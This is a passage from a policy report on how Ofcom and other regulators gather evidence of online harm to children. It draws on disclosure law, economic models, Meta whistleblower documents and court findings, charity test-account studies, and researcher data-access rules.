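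The following month the court decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned a California law on content moderation. The law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they enforced their rules. The state published the reports. California argued that this was ordinary commercial disclosure, like a list of ingredients. The court disagreed because companies had to take a position on politically contested questions, such as what counts as disinformation.

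In both cases the court applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Few laws survive this test. In February 2025 California settled with X, agreeing not to enforce the disputed reporting provisions and to pay some of X's legal costs. In March 2025 a district judge blocked the whole design code while the case continued, and California appealed. X has since sued New York over a similar reporting law.

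The rulings do not forbid all compulsory reporting. In *NetChoice*, the court objected to reports about children's exposure to disfavoured speech, but said that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be acceptable. On that reasoning, an American state could probably require firms to report how often strangers message children, or how many hours children spend on a feed at night. It would have more difficulty requiring them to report how many children had seen clips promoting eating disorders, which is close to what Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X.

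American firms have also used the First Amendment against Ofcom. The forum 4chan and another site asked a US court to declare Ofcom's demands unenforceable in the United States. Ofcom then fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its information requests. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a British court to order internet providers to block a site, but that would not produce the missing documents.

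### When disclosure discourages testing

Disclosure rules can also reduce the amount of evidence that exists. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) modelled firms that choose whether to investigate the risks of their products. A firm that must disclose everything it learns has less reason to investigate, because it cannot keep a bad result to itself. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of what firms already know, but firms learn less than they would under voluntary disclosure, so either rule can be better for society.

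In a hypothetical example, a safety test costs a firm 2 and has a 60 per cent chance of a good result. Publishing a good result earns the firm 10, and disclosing a bad one costs it 12.

| | Firm can hide a bad result | Firm must disclose a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Bad result | 0 | 0.4 × −12 = −4.8 |
| Cost of the test | −2 | −2 |
| Expected value of testing | 4 | −0.8 |

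A firm will run the test if it can hide a bad result but not if it must disclose one, in which case the regulator will learn nothing. Firms that are more confident in their products would still test. With these figures, testing pays under forced disclosure if the chance of a good result is above about 64 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if firms can hide bad results. The disclosure rule therefore stops tests of the more doubtful products, which a regulator would most like to see tested.

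The example assumes that outsiders infer nothing from silence, so a firm loses nothing by having no test result to show. If customers or regulators treated silence as a warning sign, and the firm lost more than 0.8 because of it, the firm would do better to test even under forced disclosure. Liability can also change the outcome. Polinsky and Shavell found that the two rules are equivalent under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. But Wagner pointed out that injured people often struggle to prove what caused the harm.

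Platforms run A/B tests for profit, so a disclosure rule is more likely to change what they measure than to stop them from testing. For example, a platform might stop surveying teenagers about how they feel after using a new feed.

The regulator can fix this by requiring firms to run the test as well as disclose the result. In the example, a firm would comply if it expected to lose more than 0.8 by refusing. If the regulator catches half of the firms that skip the test, the penalty must be above 1.6. Out of 100 such firms, about 40 would then have a bad result to disclose. If firms had to disclose results but were free to skip the test, the regulator would see none of these results. Laws that make firms prove safety before sale take this approach further.

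If a firm tests only because it is required to, it may choose a test that is unlikely to find anything, so the regulator also has to control the test's design. Ofcom can do this when it orders an individual test. Its measure on safety metrics applies more widely, but doesn't require a platform to test changes it would rather not try.

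## What do whistleblowers and court cases reveal?

When Ofcom called for evidence on illegal harms in 2022, Meta referred it to the company's published reports on how rarely users see content that breaks its rules. A year earlier, Meta had asked a large sample of Instagram users about bad experiences in the past week, and their answers suggested far more harm than the published reports did. Even with the powers it gained later, Ofcom could hardly have requested that survey, because few people outside the company knew it existed. A former employee and a lawsuit made it public.

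Internal documents can also record which remedies a company tried and why it dropped them. Companies rarely volunteer this information in response to formal requests. Meta is the best-documented case among online platforms.

### Three rounds of disclosure

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the US financial regulator and the *Wall Street Journal*, then testified to the Senate. In one internal study, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that some of its research had involved only about 40 teenagers, and that on 11 of 12 problems, all except body image, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Both sides relied on girls' beliefs about what caused their feelings, which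 are weak evidence of the actual cause.

The documents also described Instagram's test of a possible remedy, hiding "like" counts, which show how many people approve of a post. According to the *Journal*, staff told the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2020 that they had seen no change in overall measures of well-being. The company made hidden counts an option in 2021 anyway, partly because executives thought it would look good. Anyone who knew only about the launch would have overestimated the evidence that hiding the counts helped users.

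Haugen's disclosures also led officials to demand more. That November, state attorneys general opened a nationwide investigation. *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram's Impact on Young People* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2021) cited "Meta's own documents" as evidence of harm.

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user protection until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, he recalls that goals teams set based on the harm users experienced disappeared once senior executives reviewed them. He pressed for a careful survey because Meta made its decisions with data. He sent the findings to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021 and testified about them to the Senate in November 2023.

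In September 2025, two former researchers from Meta's virtual-reality division, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn described a visit to a German family in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered staff to delete the record. Documents that current and former employees gave to Congress suggested that, after Haugen's disclosures, Meta advised researchers to involve lawyers in sensitive work and to describe findings more vaguely. Meta called the claims at the hearing "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It also said that privacy law can require companies to delete data about children under 13, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in the division since 2022.

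No court has tested these claims. If they are true, fear of further leaks made later research less informative, much as compulsory disclosure can discourage testing in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

### Prevalence and the survey of bad experiences

Meta's main published measure of harm is "prevalence", the estimated share of all content views that go to posts breaking its rules. Béjar's survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), instead asked users what had happened to them. According to Meta's presentation of the results, which became a court exhibit in January 2024, Instagram asked a random sample of users about five problems each, drawn at random from a list of 22. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Users could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, earlier, or never. Almost 240,000 people took part, according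 to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group CCDH.

The table compares the survey with the prevalence figures that Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, published for Meta.

| | Published prevalence on Instagram | BEEF survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Share of content views | Share of users, for the previous seven days |
| Period | July to September 2021 | 27 June to 8 July 2021 |
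| Hate | 0.02% | 25.3% had seen discrimination based on identity |
| Bullying | 0.05–0.06% | 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls aged 13 to 15 had been targets |
| Unwanted sexual advances | No equivalent figure | 11.9% had received them |

The figures for hate don't contradict each other, because one measures the share of views and the other the share of users who see any hate in a week. If a user sees 1,500 posts a week and 0.02 per cent of them are hateful, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. A prevalence of two views in 10,000 is therefore compatible with a quarter of users seeing hate in a week.

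This does not explain the whole gap. Users who had seen hate reported seeing it three to four times that week on average. At a prevalence of 0.02 per cent, the average user would have to view roughly 3,800 to 5,100 posts a week for that to happen. Different definitions probably account for much of the rest, since users reported whatever they regarded as discrimination, while Meta counted only posts that broke its rules.

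Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the survey had not precisely defined unwanted advances, according to *His job was to make Instagram safe* (2023). Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports that 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity. Stone said this figure came from users' accounts of their experiences, not from a review of posts.

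Meta's rules can fail to cover real harm. Media Matters, a media watchdog, notes that the rules did not clearly prohibit adults from flooding a teenager's posts with kiss emojis. In the survey, 69 per cent of recent unwanted sexual advances came through private messages, and 94 per cent came from strangers. A parent or regulator would want to know how often such contact happens, whether or not it breaks a rule.

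Meta also had outside auditors examine its prevalence figures. Its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) assesses the figures against criteria that Meta's management chose. An audit against those criteria can confirm that Meta calculated prevalence as it said it did, but not that prevalence is the right thing to measure.

Meta also used the survey to test remedies, which matters more for writing a code. It put some of the questions to a control group that had not received its well-being teams' recent work. Compared with that group, other users reported fewer disturbing violent images and less trouble posting, but more concern about privacy. The presentation reports no other significant differences, although Meta had chosen a sample large enough to detect a change of one percentage point. This suggests much of the teams' work in that period had little effect on the problems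 it was meant to address, at least in the short run.

### What the courts found

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. This process, called discovery, usually takes years and covers emails and chat messages as well as formal reports. The public may not see the results at first. When 33 states sued Meta in October 2023, they had to black out many paragraphs of their 233-page complaint because Meta had marked the information confidential, according to Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023).

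New Mexico brought its own case in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. A judge then heard further evidence without a jury. In August, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) held that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards prevention and treatment.

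The judge relied on internal documents about particular features. In a June 2019 document, Meta staff reported that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote that People You May Know, which suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80 per cent of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Witnesses also described a 2018 report in which staff called autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like". Such evidence connects a harm to a design choice, which is very hard for outsiders to do.

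The court also found that Meta's prevalence reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young people. *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that a Meta data scientist told the jury that banned content made up only 0.35 per cent of what teenagers see. At that rate, a teenager who sees 1,000 posts a week would see three or four banned ones.

Meta's expert witnesses argued that scientific studies do not establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge considered their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole. Meta says it will appeal and that the claims against it "misrepresent the facts" (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

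Allegations in other lawsuits deserve less weight than these findings. The US Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025) alleges that Meta estimated in 2023 that it ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of the roughly 100,000 valid reports it received each week about fraudulent messages. American school districts allege that Meta abandoned a 2020 experiment after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Nobody outside the company can determine why it stopped the study without seeing the protocol and the data.

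The larger group of states went to trial on 18 August 2026 and settled eight days later. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion and add child-safety measures. The deal resolved claims by 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The trial could have put Zuckerberg on the stand, Maxwell notes in *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (2026). A settlement can protect children sooner than a verdict, but it also ends the questioning of witnesses. At the hearing where she approved the deal, the judge raised concerns about Meta's handling of legal privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

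### Better on harm than on remedies

The New Mexico judge agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms contribute to problematic use, but ordered no change to any of them. Federal law and the First Amendment limit a court's power over how a platform presents other people's content. Restricting Meta alone would also have damaged the company while teenagers moved to its rivals, and the judge found the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational". Even after a long trial with extensive internal evidence of harm, the court therefore relied mainly on Meta for workable remedies and largely adopted the company's proposals on age checks and problematic use.

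The states' settlement goes further in some respects, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Teenagers can choose a non-personalised feed, and an independent auditor will check compliance. The settlement also partly solves the problem of competition, because the default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 falls to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms. A regulator can avoid this problem more easily, because its code applies to the whole industry.

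The judge and the states restricted like counts for minors, even though Instagram's own test had found no overall effect on well-being. The restriction may still help a vulnerable minority whose benefit would not show up in an average, but there is little published evidence that it does.

The settlement's ban on cosmetic-surgery filters for minors has a clearer history. These filters make a user's face look surgically altered. Instagram temporarily banned them in 2019, so it knew a ban was feasible. The states alleged that Zuckerberg rejected a permanent ban in 2020, citing demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. If so, he applied an evidence threshold much like the one campaigners criticise at Ofcom, but unlike Ofcom, he could have ordered a study.

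Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for each design feature will look weaker when researchers test features one at a time, because the combination is what matters for children. Internal A/B tests usually change one thing at a time, and Ofcom largely assesses measures individually, so both may undervalue a package of changes.

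Internal documents have other limits as a basis for a code. Plaintiffs and whistleblowers select what supports their case, and a regulator reading only their selection would miss tests that found no harm. The documents also arrive late: eight years passed between the 2018 report on "addictive-like" features and the New Mexico judgment, and Instagram changed considerably in that time. Finally, the documents describe one company, while a 2024 survey cited in the judgment found that more American teenagers used YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram.

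### What the law protects

The table summarises three laws that protect employees who report a danger.

| | UK | EU | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Workers | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Staff who assess or manage serious safety risks at frontier AI developers |
| What they can report | Signs of a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health or safety, among others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
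| Where they can report it | Their employer or a named regulator, such as Ofcom | An internal channel or a public authority | The state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company |

British law protects a worker who reports to a named regulator only if the worker reasonably believes that the matter falls within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true. The conditions for going to the press are stricter. A contract cannot override these protections, but they may not help a researcher who works in California on a product used in Britain.

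The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Until August 2026, the Office could promise confidentiality but not full legal protection, because the EU whistleblower directive did not yet cover breaches of the AI Act. Under the directive, an employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI developers to use contracts or policies to prevent protected reports. It also requires the largest developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. These protections do not cover an engineer whose job does not involve safety risk, although the state's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected lawbreaking.

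All three laws are designed for reports of wrongdoing or danger, but a regulator writing a code also needs to hear about remedies that work. Suppose an employee of the invented video platform knows that the altered feed halved teenagers' exposure to harmful clips at little cost. If shelving the feed broke no law, the three laws may not protect the employee for reporting the result, and an ordinary confidentiality agreement could forbid disclosing it.

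Agreements not to criticise a former employer can also discourage people from speaking. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, to stop promoting her memoir criticising the company because her severance agreement included such a clause. She testified to the Senate the following month. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a similar promise risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

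### Lawsuits over AI systems

Discovery works less well when the evidence is inside software. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a "Catch-22" in which a claimant must show the court why access to an AI system is necessary, but often cannot do so without information that only the developer has. The developer can also object that access would reveal trade secrets, invade users' privacy or cost too much.

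TrueAllele is a program that interprets DNA evidence in criminal cases. Parties disputed access to its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In 2015, a California court thought published studies and descriptions of the method were sufficient. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies offered as proof of the program's reliability.

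The defence in New Jersey could also point to a similar program called FST, whose code another court had ordered its owner to disclose. Those who inspected it found that the program left out some genetic data, that its documentation didn't mention this, and that the omission could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Without that earlier order, the defence would have found it much harder to explain why it needed to see the code in its own case.

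These cases mostly involved criminal defendants and older software, so the rate of refusal may differ in lawsuits over chatbots. Modern AI makes the problem worse in other ways, because a developer may update or withdraw a model before anyone can examine the version that did the harm, and a claimant with access may lack the computing power to test it. Cen and colleagues suggest that courts accept substitutes. For example, a claimant who can query the model freely and read the relevant user logs may not need to see its internal workings. They also find that when court-ordered disclosure exposes clear flaws, the parties often settle, so regulators may never learn the details.

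### From a court exhibit to a code

After the BEEF survey became a court exhibit, the Molly Rose Foundation attached it to a response to Ofcom's consultation on the first codes. The Online Safety Act Network's *Full Response to Ofcom's Consultation on Protecting People from Illegal Harms Online* also quoted Béjar's view that regulators would have to compel platforms to address harm to teenagers.

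No code measure is publicly known to have changed as a result of these disclosures. The closest match is Ofcom's recommendation that platforms not suggest children's accounts to strangers, which the evidence on People You May Know strongly supports. But Ofcom proposed that measure in November 2023, before New Mexico sued. Haugen more plausibly influenced the Online Safety Act itself, because she gave evidence in October 2021 to the parliamentary committee examining the draft bill. The FDA's case on cigarettes, which drew on company papers from smokers' lawsuits, is a better example of a regulator using such material.

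Leaked and court-ordered documents may be more useful to Ofcom as a guide to what information to demand. Meta's presentation includes a plan to launch a second BEEF survey in December 2021. Ofcom could request the results of that survey and any later ones, including the comparisons with control groups. It could also ask TikTok, Snap and YouTube whether they have run similar surveys.

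## What can charities and researchers measure from outside?

Outsiders can read Meta's internal surveys only if someone leaks them or a court releases them. But they can open an Instagram account, give their age as 15 and record what the app shows them. Charities and academics have gathered much of their evidence this way. They also use surveys, records that users hand over and casework from helplines. From these methods, a regulator can learn a good deal about what children see, but much less about which change to a product would help.

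### Five ways to look in

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | What a service shows to a certain kind of user | How many real users are like that |
| Surveys | How many people remember an experience | What the service actually showed them |
| Data donated by users | What real people saw and did | Whether the volunteers resemble other users |
| Casework from victims' services | New kinds of harm, and how they unfold | How common they are |
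| Tests of a safety feature | Whether the feature works as advertised | How much safer it makes users overall |

Surveys are the easiest way to estimate how widespread a harm is. The Independent's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* (2025) reports on a Molly Rose Foundation survey of nearly 2,000 young people. Half of the girls said they had come across harmful content, such as posts about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, within a single week. But surveys rely on memory, and on respondents and researchers meaning the same thing by "harmful".

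Researchers can use donated data to study what people see online without relying on their memories. People in Britain and the EU can ask a platform for a copy of their data and pass it on to researchers, or install a browser extension that records what they see. Companies can obstruct this. Laura Edelson, now co-director of the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy, helped run a project in which thousands of volunteers shared the adverts Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying the project broke its rules and put users' privacy at risk.

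One child's records can be powerful evidence. Molly Russell, after whom the foundation is named, died in 2017 aged 14. LBC reports that her inquest found she had seen 2,100 posts about suicide, self-harm and depression on Instagram alone in her last six months, which is 11 or 12 a day.

Casework can reveal a harm before anyone thinks to survey it. Andy Burrows, the foundation's chief executive, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had warned Ofcom in January 2024 about "com groups", online networks that groom children into self-harm and suicide. He said Ofcom made only a passing reference to the groups when it updated its Register of Risks that December (*Online Safety Act*, transcript, 2025).

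Charities compile figures from official records. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) cites the NSPCC's count of more than 7,000 police-recorded offences of sexual communication with a child in 2023/24. This was 89 per cent more than in 2017/18, when the offence came into force. Some of the rise may reflect police and victims becoming familiar with a new offence.

### What two platforms recommended to a 15-year-old girl

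For the Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), researchers used TikTok and Instagram accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl in the UK. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they looked up hashtags linked to suicide, self-harm and depression and analysed the most popular posts. This also gave the platforms' algorithms evidence that the accounts were interested in these subjects. In May and June 2025, the researchers watched 300 Instagram Reels and 342 TikTok videos in the order the platforms recommended them.

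They classified 97 per cent of the Reels and 96 per cent of the TikTok videos as likely to be harmful, particularly in large amounts. The definition included themes of intense hopelessness and despair, so these figures don't mean that nearly every video promoted suicide. The broad definition has some support from Ofcom, which decided in April 2025 that content promoting depression, hopelessness and despair can harm children, particularly when they see a lot of it.

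Meta disagreed with the findings and called the methodology limited. TikTok said the findings did not reflect people's real experience on the platform. Both companies also said that, of the relevant rule-breaking content they removed, they found 99 per cent before anyone reported it. This figure does not show how much rule-breaking content a platform misses.

TikTok's objection has some merit, and the foundation says it did not try to mimic how teenagers behave or to represent a typical child. But an average across all teenagers could hide harm to a small vulnerable group, as it can in an A/B test.

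Amnesty International's *TikTok still steering vulnerable children and young people* (2025) reports a similar pattern in France, where teenage test accounts engaged with mental health content. Within three to four hours on the feed, TikTok was showing them videos that romanticised suicide.

Another of the foundation's findings did not depend on sampling. Ofcom's code calls for children to be able to give negative feedback on recommended content. Both platforms had introduced this option, but they also let users give positive feedback, including on videos about suicidal thoughts. Users who did so received a message saying they would see more of the same for 30 days. The foundation accused the companies of "gaming" the code. Whether or not the companies meant to, Ofcom could use this finding directly, because it shows a practice that the measure's wording did not rule out.

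### Testing Instagram's safety tools

In September 2024 Meta moved teenagers into Instagram Teen Accounts, which have stricter default settings. A year later, Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook employee behind the survey of bad experiences, published a test of these protections with Cybersecurity for Democracy and three campaign groups. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) compares the method to crash-testing a car.

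The testers started with 53 safety features listed on a Meta web page. They set aside four that were not mainly about safety and two they could not analyse for methodological reasons, which left 47. They created accounts for teenagers, for supervising parents and for people trying to reach a teenager, and acted out a scenario for each feature. They tested the teenagers' accounts when new and again after two weeks.

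They rated 30 features (64 per cent) red, meaning ineffective or no longer available. Another nine reduced harm but had notable limitations, and eight worked as advertised. The red group includes discontinued tools such as "Take a Break", so the share of current tools that failed may be lower than 64 per cent. Still, a regulator that assumed Meta's list was current would have credited it with protections that no longer existed.

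According to The Independent, Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts and that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. Both sides could be right, since a tool that a determined adult can bypass may still reduce unwanted messages on average. Outsiders can show that the loophole exists, but only Meta has the records to show how many people use it.

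The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* reports a later audit that covered TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube as well as Instagram. The audit tested whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, so a working feature could fail just for being hard to find in the settings. Of the 86 features, 51 failed. On Snapchat, for example, adult accounts could find and message teenagers' accounts without restriction.

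### From exposure to cause

Researchers can use test accounts to find out what causes a feed to show particular content. They could set up two identical accounts, make one linger on dieting videos and compare what the feed recommends to each. A consistent difference across enough pairs would show how the feed responds to lingering on those videos.

It is much harder to show that the exposure then causes illness. Researchers can't use test accounts to measure effects on mental health, and they can't ethically assign children at random to watch suicide videos. Surveys can find that teenagers who see more of this material are more depressed, but depressed teenagers may also seek it out. The Molly Rose Foundation acknowledges that the strength of any causal link needs more research. It cites a review that found both harmful and protective effects, with the harmful ones currently predominating.

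Outside studies rarely show what a new design would do, because outsiders can test only the product that exists. In work quoted by the Online Safety Act Network, Lorna Woods and William Perrin argued in 2019 that long-term randomised trials of a platform's features are "nearly impossible without deep cooperation" from the company. They noted that Facebook often updated its software more than once a day, so the product could change during a study.

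Researchers can sometimes get around this with a browser extension that re-orders a feed on the user's own computer. But this method is difficult to use on phone apps, where teenagers do most of their scrolling. Researchers also can't use it to learn what would happen if every user had the new feed and creators changed their videos in response. In the invented example, outsiders could discover that the platform's feed leads young dieters to clips promoting eating disorders, but they could not test the altered feed and might never learn that it existed.

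### How Ofcom grades outside evidence

Ofcom's *Protecting children from harms online* (2025) explains how the regulator assessed about 550 sources for its register of risks to children. It checked each source's methodology, reliability, ethics, independence and narrative. Its earlier draft register on illegal harms had used four similar criteria:

- **Robustness of method:** how the researchers did the study, and its size and coverage
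- **Ethics:** for example, how they handled personal data
- **Independence:** whether anyone's interests might have influenced the findings
- **Narrative:** whether the commentary matches the data

*Pervasive-by-design* would probably get a mixed grade. It describes its sample and the sample's limits, but it comes from campaigners for stricter regulation, and its narrative is weaker than its data. The foundation headlined its announcement *Suicide and self-harm content still recommended at industrial scale*, but test accounts that had already engaged with such content cannot measure scale.

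Ofcom does not require perfect evidence about risk. Where it had little research on children, it used some studies of adults, preferably young adults. Where it had few sources on a type of service, it made what it considered reasonable inferences. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch objected to "unsubstantiated assumptions", and techUK wanted more figures comparing negative outcomes with neutral or positive activity. Police and crime commissioners asked for long-term studies of harm, which Ofcom acknowledged it still lacked.

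In its February 2024 response to Ofcom's first draft codes, the Online Safety Act Network complained that Ofcom applied the four criteria only to evidence about risk. The volume on measures relied heavily on companies' statements about their own practice, but the Network found no equivalent test for that evidence and no explanation of how much proof of effectiveness was enough. Ofcom later explained which factors it weighs when choosing measures, but said less about how it grades each source.

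The difference matters because charities mostly supply evidence about risk, while companies supply most of the evidence about safety measures. If Ofcom applied the independence test to both kinds of evidence, it would have to ask whether a platform's interests had influenced its claim that a safety feature works, just as it asks whether a charity's interest in finding harm has influenced its evidence.

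### What former staff can add

Some outsiders used to work at technology companies. The Integrity Institute is a membership organisation for people who work, or have worked, on safety at these companies. In October 2025 it responded to Ofcom's proposals on livestreaming, child safety and recommendation systems. In its *Response to Ofcom's Consultation on Additional Safety Measures* (2025), the institute cites its members' first-hand expertise.

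In an earlier submission, for example, the Integrity Institute told Ofcom that changes which reduce users' exposure to harmful content typically lower engagement too, so a regulator needs to understand how a company weighs one against the other. Someone who has seen those decisions made can tell Ofcom which teams run the experiments, which measurements they watch and what result usually stops a launch. Ofcom can then ask more precise questions in an information notice.

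Confidentiality agreements may prevent former employees from giving figures, and what they know goes out of date as products change. Members who still work in the industry, or hope to return, may also hold back to protect their careers. They can still describe remedies in general terms without accusing anyone of breaking the law, though whistleblower laws may not help them do this.

### Consultations and super-complaints

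Most outside evidence reaches Ofcom through consultations. Its November 2023 consultation on illegal harms drew 199 responses, and more than 100 organisations and individuals commented on the draft children's register. Ofcom added some of what they submitted to that register, including evidence on abuse that combines racism and misogyny.

But consultations are slow. Ofcom stopped taking responses on its additional safety measures on 20 October 2025 and announced its final decisions almost 13 months later. A platform can change its feed many times in that period, so a charity's test results may be out of date by the time Ofcom decides.

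Since 1 January 2026, organisations have also been able to make a "super-complaint" about features or conduct that create a material risk of significant harm. Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) sets out the procedure. The organisation must represent users or the public, act independently of the services Ofcom regulates and regularly contribute expertise to public debate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that money from a platform does not automatically disqualify an organisation.

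An organisation's complaint to Ofcom must include current, objective evidence that Ofcom can verify. If the complaint concerns only one service or company, the organisation must also explain why the issue is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. Ofcom decides within 30 days whether the organisation is eligible, then usually responds to an admissible complaint within 90 days.

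Ofcom said in a reply to a freedom of information request on 16 July 2026 that it had received no super-complaints. One possible reason is that the procedure guarantees a published response but no change to a code. Charities can already send Ofcom their research, brief journalists and give evidence to Parliament without proving that they are eligible.

### Waiting for platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data from the largest platforms and search engines. The first covers data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, and is also open to researchers at charities. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers using it in its first year faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data. In 2025 the European Commission fined X, partly for obstructing this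 kind of access.

The second covers internal data, such as records of what a platform recommended to its users. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and needs the data to study a risk to the EU. The regulator then sends the platform a request. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. Ireland's regulator handles much of this work because many of the platforms have their European headquarters there.

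This second route opened on 29 October 2025. By 20 May 2026, researchers had made almost 50 requests but had not yet obtained any data, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. The Commission and national regulators had met the platforms the day before to help launch the first requests (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*).

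If the route works, it could fill the largest gap in outside research by letting researchers compare what millions of real teenagers saw. They might also obtain the results of past experiments. But they could not use it to run a trial of a new feed, because it only gives access to data.

Researchers outside the EU can apply if they meet the criteria and their project concerns risks in the EU. Britain has moved more slowly. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require platforms to give information to researchers, but it grants no access by itself. Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* introduces a report, required by the Online Safety Act, in which the regulator considered several models. In one, researchers would have no say over what data the platforms provided. In another, a trusted intermediary would vet researchers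 and manage their access.

### Small budgets and strong views

Until researchers have such access, charities must work with much smaller samples than companies do. In Meta's 2021 survey of bad experiences, roughly 55,000 Instagram users answered each question. With a random sample of that size, a result near 50 per cent is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. If the Molly Rose Foundation's survey included 1,000 girls, the equivalent margin of error was about 3 points. Comparing two surveys of that size would not reliably detect a change of less than about 4 points, so charities might miss a real improvement after a new code took effect.

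Charities can partly make up for their lack of access to companies' internal evidence by analysing data that platforms have to publish. Burrows told the Lords committee that the foundation had analysed some 12 million moderation decisions on suicide and self-harm, which six large platforms had reported under EU law. Two of the platforms had made 98 per cent of the decisions. That gap is too large for a regulator to ignore, but a platform's low count could mean weak enforcement, less harmful content or a different way of recording decisions. Burrows argued that requiring platforms to use detection software would achieve little unless Ofcom also set a standard for results.

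Charities also have their own interests. The Molly Rose Foundation, founded by Molly Russell's family and friends, wants a stronger Online Safety Act. The report on Teen Accounts opens with a foreword by two bereaved parents and urges Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, but Cybersecurity for Democracy stated that it took no part in writing the section on legislation and does not endorse bills. Alarming results attract press coverage and donations, so a charity has little reason to publicise a test in which a platform did well.

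These interests are a reason to check charities' work, and outsiders can check much of it. Ofcom commissioned a pilot study of test accounts in 2023 and has since used accounts of its own to investigate X. If Ofcom doubts a charity's finding about a feed, it can repeat the test within weeks, though the feed may have changed by then.

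## What happens when the firm has to prove safety?

Ofcom has to justify a measure before putting it in a code, so a gap in the evidence usually leaves platforms free to carry on as before. Other laws reverse the burden of proof. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so missing data delay the sale.

Suppose the invented video platform earns £1 million a week from showing its feed to under-18s, and a good study of the feed would take a year. If the regulator has to prove harm, the platform earns £52 million while the study runs, and more if it can slow the study down. If the platform has to prove safety first, it loses £1 million for every week the study is late. It therefore wants the study finished quickly, but it also wants a favourable result.

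A legislature that shifts the burden of proof to the firm still has to decide how much proof is enough, who judges it and whether the product can stay on sale in the meantime. The laws on medicines, chemicals and hazardous industries differ on all three points.

### Medicines wait for approval

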